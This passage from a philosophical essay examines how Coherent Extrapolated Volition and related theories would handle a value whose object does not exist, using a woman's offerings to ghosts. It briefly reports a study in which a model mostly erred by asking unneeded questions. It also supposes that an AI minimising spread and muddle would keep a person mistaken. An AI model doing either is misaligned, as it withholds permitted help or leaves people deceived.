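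Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that definitions of this kind are imprecise, since nothing seems to determine which assumptions belong to the definition. He thinks this is normally harmless, but that in special cases it leaves a word's reference indeterminate, and people then have to refine the word. This helps explain why heat is such an easy example. On most definitions of heat, the word refers to moving particles, whereas what "ghost" refers to depends heavily on how much of the belief the definition includes.

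### "There are no ghosts" and "ghosts are not as we thought"

Lewis assumes that a word refers to whatever fits the beliefs associated with it. Many philosophers prefer a causal-historical theory, on which a word refers to whatever people were in contact with when they began to use it, even if they were wrong about it. Stich (1992), in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, shows how much this choice can matter for eliminativism, the claim that beliefs and desires don't exist, just as witches don't. Eliminativists argue that common sense is badly wrong about what causes behaviour, and conclude that the word "belief" refers to nothing. But perhaps beliefs exist and common sense is mistaken about them.

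Stich argues that if a word refers only to what fits our beliefs exactly, then any error in those beliefs means that the thing doesn't exist. Scientists will surely correct every present theory in some detail over the next century, so nothing we now believe in would exist. If reference instead depends on causal history, it is hard to see how anything could fail to exist. We might as well say that phlogiston is real, that it is what we now call oxygen, and that earlier chemists "were just wrong about a lot of things". Stich first looked for a theory of reference between these extremes. He then decided that there are many acceptable accounts, each suited to a different purpose, and that "there are no beliefs" has no definite truth value until we specify which account we are using. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he withdrew his earlier argument for eliminativism because it had depended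 on a theory of reference.

The difference between eliminating something and reinterpreting it can be small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* reports a view that people who talked about Zeus's thunderbolts were talking about electrical discharges. The encyclopedia also quotes W. V. Quine, who called the distinction between eliminating mental states and explaining them physically "unreal".

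Bishop and Stich (1998) argue in *The Flight to Reference* that the usual way of using a theory of reference to settle whether something exists can't work. A philosopher picks a relation between words and things, shows that some word does or doesn't bear that relation to anything, and concludes that the thing does or doesn't exist. The last step uses a principle that looks trivial, for example that something is a ghost if and only if "ghost" refers to it. Bishop and Stich agree that real reference must obey this principle, but anyone who proposes a relation has to show that it does too, and they know of nobody who has tried. Rival theories link the same words to different things, so at most one of them can be right.

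In a rescue, the choice between "Ana's ghosts don't exist" and "Ana's ghosts exist and are memories" may therefore depend on the theory of reference used. Yudkowsky leans towards the second description, and writes that good reductionists should say how things exist "if they have any scrap of reality". If the programmers share this inclination, the dynamic will look for something real that Ana's value could be about, but if they treat ghosts as Lewis treats phlogiston, it will report that nothing real fits.

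It isn't clear that Ana should care who wins this argument. Suppose everyone adopted the causal theory, traced the word "ghost" back to the experiences of the bereaved, and told Ana that ghosts exist and consist of memories. She would have no more reason to make offerings than before, because memories can't feel content. Jackson (2009), in *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference*, identifies a way out for Stich, who can reject the step that makes the debate about what exists depend on reference. A dynamic could likewise set aside what "ghost" refers to and try to determine which features of her ancestors Ana cared about. That is a question about Ana's mind, and it may not have a definite answer.

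### A translation that never fails

The most explicit procedure for moving a value from one ontology to another comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an artificial agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at some temperature. This goal depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms, which would leave the goal undefined. De Blanc rejects the easy solution of defining the goal by what the agent perceives, which would work across both ontologies because its senses stay the same. His reason is much the same as Ana's for refusing the pill: he wants the agent to change the world, and its perceptions are only a proxy for that.

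He works with simple models that have a finite number of hidden states. An action moves the model from one state to another, with certain probabilities, and each state produces an observation. The old model comes with a utility function U. To give utilities to the states of a new model, he looks for a mapping φ that assigns to every new state s a probability distribution over old states r. The new utility is then the average:

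U′(s) = Σ φ(r | s) U(r)

To choose φ, he also looks for a mapping in the opposite direction and measures how closely each model can reproduce the other. Translating a new state into old states, taking an action there, and translating back should give the same result as the new model's prediction for that action. The two models should also predict the same observations. He adds up the mismatches using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the mappings that minimize the total.

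De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The search got stuck on several different solutions, so he ran it ten times and kept the best. In that solution, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, and the middle square corresponds about equally to the two old middle squares. The right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is the desired result.

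The procedure has no way to indicate that a new state corresponds to nothing in the old model. The probabilities in φ add up to 1 for every new state, so each one receives an average of old utilities. If the models have little in common, the total mismatch will be large, but de Blanc gives no threshold at which the agent should conclude that the object of its goal is missing.

Such a limit wouldn't help with Ana's ghosts anyway. Suppose a machine has a very simple version of her old beliefs, with only two states. In one, the ghosts are content, which is worth 10, and there is smoke from the incense. In the other, they are unhappy, which is worth 0, and there is no smoke. Making an offering leads to the first state and withholding it leads to the second. The machine then learns that there are no ghosts. Its new model also has two states, a tended shrine with smoke and a neglected one without.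 Offerings lead to the tended shrine just as they once led to contented ghosts, and the observations match too. The best mapping between the two models has a total mismatch of zero and gives the tended shrine a utility of 10, so the machine will keep burning incense.

This follows because de Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the label "contented ghosts" has no effect on the result. A more elaborate model of ghosts, with moods that changed by themselves, would fit less well, but the procedure would still assign a number to every state of the new model.

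A different belief about ghosts would produce a different substitute. Suppose the machine believes that unhappy ghosts make the family ill, then learns that illness strikes half the time whatever anyone does. The best mapping now counts a healthy family as contented ghosts, so the goal becomes the family's health. I calculate a mismatch of about 3.8 on de Blanc's measure, using natural logarithms, but the procedure still returns this answer, just as it returns the perfect one.

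De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. He presents it as a starting point and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values. A critic of the paper concluded that designers would also have to give the agent preferences about how its goals should translate. For Ana, this means someone must already have decided whether a tended shrine is good enough.

### Losing faith

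People who lose their religion do reinterpret their values, but there is disagreement about what happens to those values. *Ontological crisis*, the LessWrong wiki's entry on the subject, describes believers whose goals suddenly become obsolete or even nonsensical, and who have to reconstruct their preferences. A participant in an online discussion argued instead that the values don't change. A child who comes home expecting a cake and learns that his mother was too busy to bake it still likes cake. On this view, a former believer would still value God if there were one, and has only learned that the world is worse than they thought. They will look after whatever else they value, or perhaps try to create what is missing, as the child might bake a cake himself.

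Others in the discussion objected that for many believers God, unlike a cake, makes other things good, so losing him changes the worth of everything else. The first participant answered that someone who values things because God commands them values them only as a means, and that their deeper values are whatever guides them when they rebuild. He suggested defining values as whatever survives a change of ontology. That would make his claim true by definition, but we could no longer learn from it whether anything in particular survives. He also accepted that some agents would have nothing left. A robot that valued only pleasant experiences would find its universe worthless if it learned that no such experiences were possible there.

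Another participant thought a deity's absence from the physical world was no reason to stop caring about it. Mathematicians care about infinite numbers they will never find in nature, and a believer can go on consulting God in imagination. This may describe some people's faith, but it doesn't help Ana, who wants her ancestors to actually be content and could have imagined them content without spending any money.

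The hardest objection to answer was that the believer and the later apostate are the same person but different agents. Committed believers often can't imagine themselves without their faith, and would refuse to recognise the apostate as a legitimate heir. The reply was that religions encourage people to feel this way, and that apostates usually see things differently afterwards. Both statements may be true, but neither shows whose judgment should count. The apostate has the added knowledge that extrapolation is meant to supply, but the volition being extrapolated is the believer's. Ana might likewise refuse to recognise a later Ana who had sold the shrine as her legitimate heir.

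## What muddle, spread and distance detect

If Ana refused to accept the woman who sold the shrine as her heir, a dynamic would need some way to take her refusal into account. Distance might help. In Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, distance, muddle and spread are measures that affect how much the AI should do in response to a wish. If any of them also showed that a value concerned something that doesn't exist, the dynamic could treat values like Ana's with special care.

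### Three measures and a banana

Suppose the dynamic predicts a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. This uncertainty is an example of spread. It could come from quantum randomness, facts the AI doesn't know, or a calculation too long for it to carry out.

Muddle is self-contradiction. You are muddled about bananas if you wouldn't want one after getting it but would complain indignantly if you didn't get it. There may be no spread, because the AI can predict both reactions with certainty, but it can't satisfy you either way.

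Distance covers both how hard it would be to explain the volition to you today and how firm the steps were that led to it. Yudkowsky grades it roughly:

- Ground zero is what you actually decide.
- At short distance, you would readily agree once someone explained the volition to you.
- At medium distance, you would need a long course of education and argument, after which the volition would seem obvious.
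- At long distance, you would find the volition incomprehensible, as opposed to merely annoying or outrageous.

Yudkowsky calls muddle, spread and distance "ad hoc" measures and expects to replace them with something more elegant. He doesn't give a formula for any of them or say how much of each is too much.

Yudkowsky thinks that people helping each other should extrapolate each other's volition only over short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision should stand, because people are bad at extrapolating their friends and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. A machine needs different precautions. When the dynamic concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve, Yudkowsky counts this as medium distance, but he suspects that we would call it short if people routinely modified their own minds, so distance depends partly on what we are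 used to.

### "Do this" and "don't do that"

Muddle, spread and distance all weaken the case for acting on a wish, but Yudkowsky wants them to weaken "do this" wishes much faster than "don't do that" wishes. He imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The wish's specificity also matters, because steering humanity into a narrow range of futures should take more agreement than keeping it out of one.

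Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, an early response to the proposal, noticed a resemblance to his own plan for safe AI, which gives people's unhappiness more weight than their happiness. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was then called.)

This asymmetry favours some mistaken beliefs over others. Suppose one man thinks that ghosts require a yearly feast, and another thinks that they forbid building on graves. Both learn that ghosts don't exist, but both keep a vague respect for the dead that they can't explain well. That respect might be enough to prevent building on the graves but not enough to keep the feast going. The dynamic would then preserve more of the prohibitions people observed for the sake of ghosts than of the duties they performed for them, although both rested on the same error.

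Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules before he finished the essay. He decided that they belonged to a world people might choose to live in under CEV, and that the initial dynamic should include them only if they didn't make it too hard to move on from the programmers' first attempt.

Muddle and spread both add to what Yudkowsky calls chaos. He kept the rule that a young AI must not guess when there is too much chaos. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

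Hibbard expected this to happen to the whole project. A prediction of what people will want is a probability distribution over possible futures, and there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. He found it hard to imagine the extrapolation converging, however powerful the AI was.

Yudkowsky had already conceded that enough spread would make CEV unworkable. But he thought a population might be easier to predict than a person. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition, even if it couldn't predict which people would. He also wanted the extrapolation to produce a range of possibilities, and the AI to choose something acceptable across that range.

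A large number of people helps when they vary independently, because the variations tend to cancel out. It helps less with wishes about ghosts. If the AI doesn't know how one person should revise a wish about the dead, it doesn't know this for any of the millions of people who have such wishes, so an error in one case would probably be repeated in all of them.

### Believers who contradict themselves

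The essay's own example of a muddled believer is Fred, who adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong. Yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. He is muddled because he won't plan for an outcome that he would certainly complain about. Stubbornness alone wouldn't make him muddled, because a stubborn man might not mind finding the box empty.

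Suppose Ana is just as stubborn about ghosts and won't hear any doubts about them, and an AI respects this. At eighty, she learns that it knew all along that ghosts don't exist. If she would be furious that it let her go on believing in them, she is muddled in the same way as Fred. If she would say it was right to keep quiet, she isn't muddled, although she has been just as wrong about ghosts. Muddle here depends on how she deals with the possibility of error, and it would be the same if ghosts were real.

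Muddle is a better sign of incoherent concepts. Someone who wants people's choices to be free in the incoherent sense will object to a choice that came from a person's character because the character had causes, and to a choice without causes because it was an accident. This is the banana problem again, since they will reject whatever they get.

But someone with the same concept might assume that most choices are free, and be content until they examined a choice closely. Extrapolation would probably lead them to do so, because it gives them longer to think, and the muddle would eventually show up because their reactions conflicted. A person could still hold an incoherent concept without their reactions ever conflicting.

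Ana's belief in ghosts is coherent, so it needn't cause any conflict, but learning the truth might. She might feel foolish whenever she lit incense and guilty whenever she didn't. Her informed volition would then be muddled, though her original wish was clear. The muddle would be a sign that something had gone wrong, but not that ghosts don't exist, because people can feel just as conflicted about real things, as many dieters do about cake.

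### Circular pizza preferences

Arbital discusses a milder inconsistency, in which someone choosing between two slices of pizza at a time picks onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. No utility function fits these choices, because onions would have to score higher than themselves. Experimenters can produce circular preferences in real people by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

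It would be silly to conclude that nobody can help this person. Arbital suggests four ways:

- Offer all three toppings at once and see which they pick.
- Work out which they would enjoy most, and give them that.
- Let them choose for themselves, and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.
- Work out what they would ask for after learning about circular preferences and hearing that they have one. If the answer varies wildly with how one explains it, use one of the other three methods.

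It also lists some unhelpful responses. One could refuse to deal with the person until their preferences are consistent, or make error noises like a computer in a film. One could give them green peppers, which they like less than any of the three, because green peppers are one's own favourite. Or one could give them pepperoni because it would taste best to them, even though they are vegetarian.

Suppose Ana has learned the truth and her preferences now go in a circle. She would rather keep up the incense offerings as a way of remembering her grandmother than stop, because stopping feels cold. She would rather stop than give the money to her relatives, who would quarrel over it. But she would rather give it to them than spend it on incense. An AI could offer her all three options together, or leave her to choose. Giving her whatever she would enjoy most is less promising, since she refused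 the pill that offered peace of mind. If what she wants depends on how someone describes the circle to her, the AI could go back to the simpler methods.

These methods help with the pizza because it exists, so the slice the person wants is among the options even if they are unsure which one it is. Ana originally wanted her ancestors to be content, but they are gone, and none of her three options gives her that. Ranking the three in a perfectly consistent order would remove the circle, but it wouldn't make what she originally wanted possible.

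A circle may not even be a sign of muddle. Suppose someone's taste in pizza depends on their mood, they are in each of three moods equally often, and within each mood their ranking is consistent:

- onions, pineapple, mushrooms;
- pineapple, mushrooms, onions;
- mushrooms, onions, pineapple.

Someone whose preferences depend on their mood can pick onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions, each two times out of three. Anyone who recorded only the usual choice from each pair would find a circle, even though the person's choices are consistent within each mood. There is some evidence of this pattern in language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that, across seven models and four tasks, a mixture of several orderings often explained inconsistent choices better than a single utility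 function did. This doesn't show that people are the same, but it shows how spread could look like muddle.

When there is spread, an AI can leave options open and wait for the person to decide, but waiting may not help if the person would reject every outcome.

### Three endings for Ana

Yudkowsky doesn't say how to calculate spread, but entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, can stand in for it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

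H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin toss has 1, and three equally likely outcomes have about 1.58. The 30% chance of wanting a banana gives an entropy of 0.88 bits.

Suppose an informed Ana would do one of three things: stop the offerings and keep the money, continue them as remembrance, or give the money to her living relatives. Continuing is a realistic possibility. Pew Research Center (2024) found that at least half of religiously unaffiliated adults in five Asian societies had recently offered food or drink to honour or care for their ancestors, though some of them may believe in spirits despite having no religion.

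Suppose also that Ana's choice depends on the order of the steps in her extrapolation. She might learn the facts first and then decide what to do, or she might first reflect on why she cares about her ancestors and then learn that there are no ghosts. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| | Stop | Remembrance | Living relatives | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts first | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.16 |
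| Reflection first | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.36 |
| Both routes, counted equally | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| One fixed repair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the three terms are 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, which add up to 1.156 bits. An Ana who learns the facts first will probably stop the offerings, while one who reflects first will more likely continue them or help her family. If the dynamic weights both routes equally, the entropy of the combined distribution is close to the maximum of 1.58 bits, so the three endings are almost equally likely.

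Some of this uncertainty comes from not knowing which route to use. The average entropy of the two routes is 1.26 bits, so choosing between them would remove 0.30 bits on average. The remaining 1.26 bits is uncertainty about Ana herself, which would be there even if everybody agreed on the route. (Whether one of the routes has a better claim to be hers is another matter.)

The figure also depends on how we list the endings. If we split "living relatives" into her children and her cousins, with a probability of 0.125 each, the combined entropy rises from 1.56 to 1.81 bits, although nothing about Ana has changed. An AI told to stop guessing above 1.7 bits would therefore stop only if the list separated the children from the cousins.

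### Certainty from a built-in rule

In the last row of the table, the programmers decided in advance that any wish about the dead becomes a wish to remember them. The dynamic therefore returns the same ending every time, with no spread. It does better on this measure than either route that tries to predict what Ana would do, but its certainty comes from the programmers' rule. The AI would be equally certain if Ana found remembrance pointless.

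Something similar happens in current AI systems. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four language models questions about preferences, some of which had no settled answer. For example, if someone ranks four items a, b, c, d from best to worst, the ranking doesn't determine whether they would prefer a bundle of a and d or a bundle of b and c, since the first has both the best item and the worst. In almost every case of this kind, all four models chose the bundle with the best single item. They did this even when that bundle held one item and the other held twenty, and they seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

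Telling a model that it may decline to answer doesn't entirely solve this. When Hosseini and colleagues added "not enough information" as an option to questions about incomplete rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro got better at recognising questions without an answer. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet also chose that option when the answer was settled.

One remedy is to run the extrapolation under several rules for repairing a value and see whether the result changes. Yudkowsky writes of "figuring it both ways and computing the spread", although he isn't discussing repairs there. In Ana's case, this would show that the 0 bits depended on the rule, but it would only cover the rules that someone had thought to include. A large spread also wouldn't show that the thing valued doesn't exist, because a person can be unsure between two real options. Yudkowsky mentions someone unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt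 Lake City.

### Acting without knowing

A large spread doesn't always prevent an AI from acting sensibly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give a more exact rule for when an AI should ask. For each complete set of preferences p that the person might have, let Γ(p) be the set of actions that would be acceptable. The AI then looks for actions that belong to every one of these sets:

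R = ⋂ Γ(p)

If R contains anything, the AI should pick an action from it without asking. Suppose some friends are choosing an apartment and the AI doesn't know how they rank two features. If the same apartment is best either way, the AI needn't ask. If R is empty but each p has some acceptable action, the AI should ask the question that would settle the matter.

Under this rule, Ana's 1.56 bits can matter for one decision and not for another, whereas a simple cutoff on entropy would treat both alike. No way of spending her money suits all three endings, so the AI should ask her about it. But leaving the shrine alone tonight is acceptable whether she later stops, remembers or gives, so the AI can do that without knowing which. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of choosing something acceptable across the range of possibilities.

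Li and colleagues tested several models on allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people in pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57% of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 mistakes, 303 came in tasks where it already had enough to act on, so it usually erred by being too cautious. Much of this caution seems to have depended on the prompt's wording. A separate comparison used pairs of similar tasks, one calling for action and the other for a question or a change to the request. Astra got both decisions right in 76.67% of pairs, and in 98.33% when the prompt spelled out what a response should contain. A rule against guessing can therefore produce an AI that asks too many questions, and how often it does so may depend on small details of the instructions.

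The rule also covers requests that nobody can meet, which muddle, spread and distance don't detect. If no apartment fits the friends' budget and commute, learning more about their tastes won't help, so the AI should instead propose the smallest permitted change to the request. Ana's original wish is also impossible to meet, because no action would make her ancestors content.

But this category also includes someone whose budget is too small for an apartment, even though apartments exist. The rule shows that a request is impossible, but not whether its object doesn't exist or is merely out of reach. It also assumes a list of permitted changes and a measure of how much would be lost with each. Friends can say how much further they are willing to commute, but Ana has never had to decide how much she would lose by replacing a ghost with a memory. Each test task also has only one difficulty, whereas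 Ana has two. Nobody can grant her first wish, and she hasn't decided what she wants instead.

### A clear wish about nothing

On all three measures, Ana's wish looks best before anyone tells her the truth. Muddle is low because her wish for her ancestors to be content doesn't conflict with anything else she wants. Spread is low because the AI can predict that she will want the same tomorrow. Distance is zero because she has already decided to make offerings. Learning the truth could add muddle and spread, and it would move her volition further from her present self. An AI that only tried to keep these measures low would therefore have a reason to leave her mistaken.

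A wish can do almost as well after she learns that there are no ghosts. She might settle on "if there are ghosts, let them be content" and never change her mind. This conditional wish is consistent, predictable and easy to explain, even though the ghosts it concerns don't exist.

Distance does not reliably show that a volition has lost its object, though it may seem the most promising of the three because such a volition should be hard to explain. Explaining to someone that heat is the motion of particles could take a long course in physics, although heat is real, while explaining that there are no ghosts takes one sentence. If Ana finds that sentence hard to accept, it is because she loves her grandmother and grew up believing in ghosts. It might be just as hard to persuade her of an unwelcome fact about something that exists.

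The other half of the definition, whether the dynamic reached a volition by firm steps, is more useful. The step from "there are no ghosts" to "so honour their memory" doesn't look firm, so distance might detect the missing object there. Whether it does depends on what "firm" means, which Yudkowsky doesn't define. If a firm step is one that the AI can predict with confidence, Ana's turn to remembrance may be firm, because she may be the sort of person who would obviously react that way. If a firm step has to follow logically from what she wanted before, almost no change in a person over fifty years of growing up would qualify.

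None of the measures can detect by itself that an object doesn't exist, because they compare a person's attitudes with each other or with those the person would have later. Finding out whether ghosts exist requires examining the world, which the AI does earlier in CEV, when it corrects Ana's beliefs. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), which argues for holding AI systems to standards such as accuracy and honesty, points out that "knew more" already presupposes accuracy, and that people can check accuracy against the world today, but not the final output of CEV.

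This check is only as reliable as the AI's own beliefs about the world. If the AI believed in ghosts too, it would leave Ana's wish uncorrected, and the wish would still get excellent scores for muddle, spread and distance. If the AI does correct her belief, the dynamic's output might be only that Ana wants to honour her grandmother's memory, which is a clear wish about something real and shows no sign of the correction. The programmers would need a separate record of which wishes had depended on the corrected beliefs to know that she had once wanted her grandmother to be content.

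## Whether there is a definite answer to extrapolate to

Suppose the programmers do keep such a record. According to the dynamic, Ana wants to honour her grandmother's memory, and this wish replaced a wish for her grandmother to be content. This can only be correct if there is a definite answer to what Ana would want. "Definite" can mean that the question has a factual answer (existence), that it has only one (uniqueness), or that Ana would be making a mistake if she ignored the answer (authority). An answer can have existence and uniqueness without authority. For example, there is exactly one fact about how many cups of tea Ana drank last year, but it gives her no reason to drink the same number this year.

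Let m be Ana's mind today, and let r be a route, meaning a particular order and way of giving her facts, arguments and time to reflect. Let D(m, r) be the wish she ends up with. Existence requires D(m, r) to have a value. Uniqueness requires it to have the same value for every acceptable route. Authority can't be determined from D, because it depends on why Ana should go along with the result.

### Grains of sand

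Yudkowsky thinks extrapolation has a factual answer, which an AI can approximate. In his theory of rightness on Arbital, "right" means the result of extrapolating the speaker's mind as it is when they speak. He calls this result a logical constant. Like a digit of pi that nobody has calculated yet, it stays the same even if people are uncertain or wrong about it.

He compares this with counting the grains of sand on a beach. Your brain is too slow and error-prone to do it. But if a superintelligence told you what number your brain would reach if it were fast enough and knew everything the superintelligence knew, you would learn how many grains there are. Similarly, if a trustworthy AI told you that you would decide against eating cows after thinking about it for a while, you would learn something about whether eating cows is right.

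This mostly settles whether an answer exists, even for someone as confused as Ana. Her wish is about something that doesn't exist, but there is a fact about what her brain would do in any fully specified process. The same is true of a man with the incoherent notion of free will. There is a fact about what he would say about free choices after fifty years of study, even though the question of which choices are free in his sense may have no sensible answer. One exception is a process that never settles. If Ana would alternate between burning incense and selling the shrine for as long as anyone ran the process, she would have no final wish. The programmers could set a time limit, but the answer would then depend on the limit they chose.

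It is easy to define a process that has a definite answer, though. Yudkowsky points out in the 2004 essay that someone could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it models Fred as replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the plant's leaves. That process would also have a definite output, but Fred would presumably object to it.

The comparison with sand is also weaker on uniqueness. Two people who count the grains on a beach by different methods will agree if neither makes a mistake, because the number of grains doesn't depend on the method. If two routes lead Ana to different wishes, there is no independent fact like the number of grains to show which route went wrong. Yudkowsky's function does include the conditions a person would endorse for telling valid arguments from things that merely change their mind, such as a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the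 brain. Those conditions would rule out the spiral, but they wouldn't decide whether Ana should learn about ghosts before or after reflecting on her family, unless she already has a view about that.

### Learning the same things in a different order

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines these difficulties in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He discusses the view that what is valuable for you depends on what an idealised version of you would value, which had been roughly his own best guess. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" into a slot for its goals. Anyone can make Clippy cleverer and then check that the slot still contains the same words. People have no such slot, only a "jumbled, interconnected mess" of beliefs, habits and feelings, and idealising is meant to get clear values out of it. On this view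 a person's values are whatever comes out at the end, so nobody can test a way of idealising someone by checking whether it preserved their values.

Carlsmith suspects that the order in which someone learns things could affect the values they end up with, even if they eventually learn everything. Real values often form this way. In his example, you meet Suzy, who likes the Stoics and cryptocurrency, and you move to Delaware with her for her medical training. There you start reading Seneca and make friends with libertarians. Yudkowsky accepted something similar about Fred, who comes from an island where nobody has heard of AI. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred spent years learning enough to write an AI, different quantum branches of Fred would probably write different ones.

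A false belief gives order more room to matter. Write F for learning the truth and R for reflecting on one's reasons. Fred can do these in either order and he will ask for box B, because he wants the diamond throughout and it stays where it is. Now suppose Ana reflects first. She notices that the offerings are the only occasion on which all her cousins meet, and she comes to value the gathering for itself, so when she learns that there are no ghosts, she keeps it going. If she learns the truth first, she stops the offerings and the cousins drift apart. When she reflects years later on what the offerings meant to her, she mostly feels foolish. Each Ana knows every general fact that the other knows, but:

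F(R(m)) ≠ R(F(m))

Different ways of extrapolating Fred's wishes converge on the same answer, because even if he made a mistake along the way, he could still open the boxes and see where the diamond is. Ana has nothing comparable to check her wish against.

How often this would happen is unknown. Carlsmith offers path-dependence as a possibility and allows that most routes might converge. Nobody has tested this by taking the same person through the process twice from the same starting point.

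### "Your ancestors live on only in you"

The philosopher Richard Brandt defined a good thing as one that it is rational to desire, and a rational desire as one that would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman (1988) describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the patient repeatedly and vividly pictures to himself every item that could affect his desires, drawing on the propositions that the science of the day accepts, other publicly supported facts, and the principles of logic. Brandt meant this to be "value-free", so that the patient's desires change only in response to this information and not because someone tells him what to want.

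Velleman objects that the same facts move people differently depending on how they are represented. A person might read how many people a famine has killed, see the number as a bar on a chart, or look at photographs of the dead. If each would leave them with a different desire, then "what you would desire after facing the facts" doesn't describe one set of desires. Asking for the most vivid presentation won't always help, because two presentations can be equally vivid but draw attention to different things.

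Ana could hear the news about ghosts in two ways:

- There are no ghosts.
- Your ancestors live on only in you.

The sentences differ slightly in meaning because the second alludes to her memories and her resemblance to her relatives. But a fully informed Ana knows about those anyway, so either sentence can summarize the same facts. After hearing the first, she may put the incense away. After hearing the second, she may feel more responsible for her ancestors than before, because a memory can't look after itself as ghosts presumably could to some extent.

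Wording matters less when the thing in question is real. If one person tells Fred that the diamond is in box B and another tells him that box A is empty, he will ask for box B either way. Wording matters more when the ontology is false, because someone has to choose how to describe the world without the missing thing. The choice between saying that ghosts don't exist and saying that ghosts are really memories mattered little in the earlier discussion of reference. It may matter a great deal for Velleman's purposes, because Ana might drop her value if she hears one description and keep it if she hears the other.

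Vividness could even favour one side. Ana can picture her grandmother's hands or hear her grandmother's laugh in her own, but it's much harder to picture a room without a ghost in it as vividly. A treatment that relied on vivid images would give her many that support remembrance and hardly any that support stopping.

The dynamic could give Ana every wording, but she would still hear them in some order. It could let her choose the wording, but she can't know what she is choosing between until she learns the truth, and by then she has already heard it in some wording.

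### What one person can know

Loeb (1995) calls full-information theories of a person's good, such as Brandt's, "enormously popular". David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) attack the assumption that one person could have all the information. Sobel and Rosati both argue that knowing what a life is like may require experiencing it from the inside, and that a single point of view can't hold every life a person might lead. Some lives depend on not knowing about other lives. Rosati also stresses that what someone can appreciate depends on their character, so giving them the capacity to appreciate everything may turn them into someone whose preferences no longer obviously matter to the original person.

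Ana's case poses this problem for full information. To compare a life among ghosts with a life without them, she would need to know what both are like. She knows what it is like to cook for a grandmother she believes is in the next room. If she learned the truth, she could remember this but not experience it again, and the memory might be embarrassing or sad. Making her forget the truth would restore the experience, but she would no longer be fully informed. The dynamic could give her a report of the other life, but this again raises the question of how to word it.

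Peter Railton's version avoids part of the difficulty. As Murphy points out, Railton is unusual in appealing to second-order desires. On his account, a person's good is what their informed self would want their present self to want. The informed Ana doesn't have to enjoy cooking for ghosts herself. She could decide that the Ana who still believes, who is eighty and whose friends all make offerings, had better keep wanting to make them. But an informed Ana who cared more about honesty might want her to stop. Railton's question is easier to ask someone who knows the truth, but different informed Anas could still answer it differently.

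### Why Ana should listen

Even if extrapolation gave a unique answer, it would still need a reason to have authority. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why anyone who thinks that people's attitudes make things good should care about improved attitudes. It makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the time is independent of the watch, and a weak battery could make the watch wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would no longer be this reason to charge the battery. Likewise, if Ana's wishes are what make offerings good for her, it's unclear why anyone should correct her wishes before acting on them.

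Sobel replied that theorists who base a person's good on that person's desires do have their own reason to prefer informed desires. Enoch wasn't satisfied and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Ana's case provides at least one such reason. Her refusal of the pill shows that she cares how her ancestors really are, so correcting her belief about them serves a desire she already has.

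In a similar case from Carlsmith, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot with no feelings. If Alfred knew, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way. Carlsmith lists eight cases that make idealisation attractive, and thinks this is basically the only one that straightforwardly involves avoiding a mistake about what one's actions achieve. In another, Betty would reject her passion for a cause if she knew that it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. In a third, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Learning the truth about the world isn't enough to resolve these two cases, because Betty and Harriet also have to decide which of their feelings count.

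Alfred's case explains why Ana should stop burning incense to make ghosts content, but not why she should take up whatever an informed Ana would do next. So Ana has more reason to follow her informed self in stopping something than in starting something new.

The claim weakens further as the idealised person becomes stranger. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, computing something he can't explain, which he says is "kind of like happiness" but probably not conscious. The present Carlsmith would rather have puppies playing in the grass. He knows he would want the mirrors after going through the procedure, but he also knows he would endorse egoism after reading a novel that turns all its readers into egoists. He can't tell from that prediction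 whether the novel would teach him something or brainwash him.

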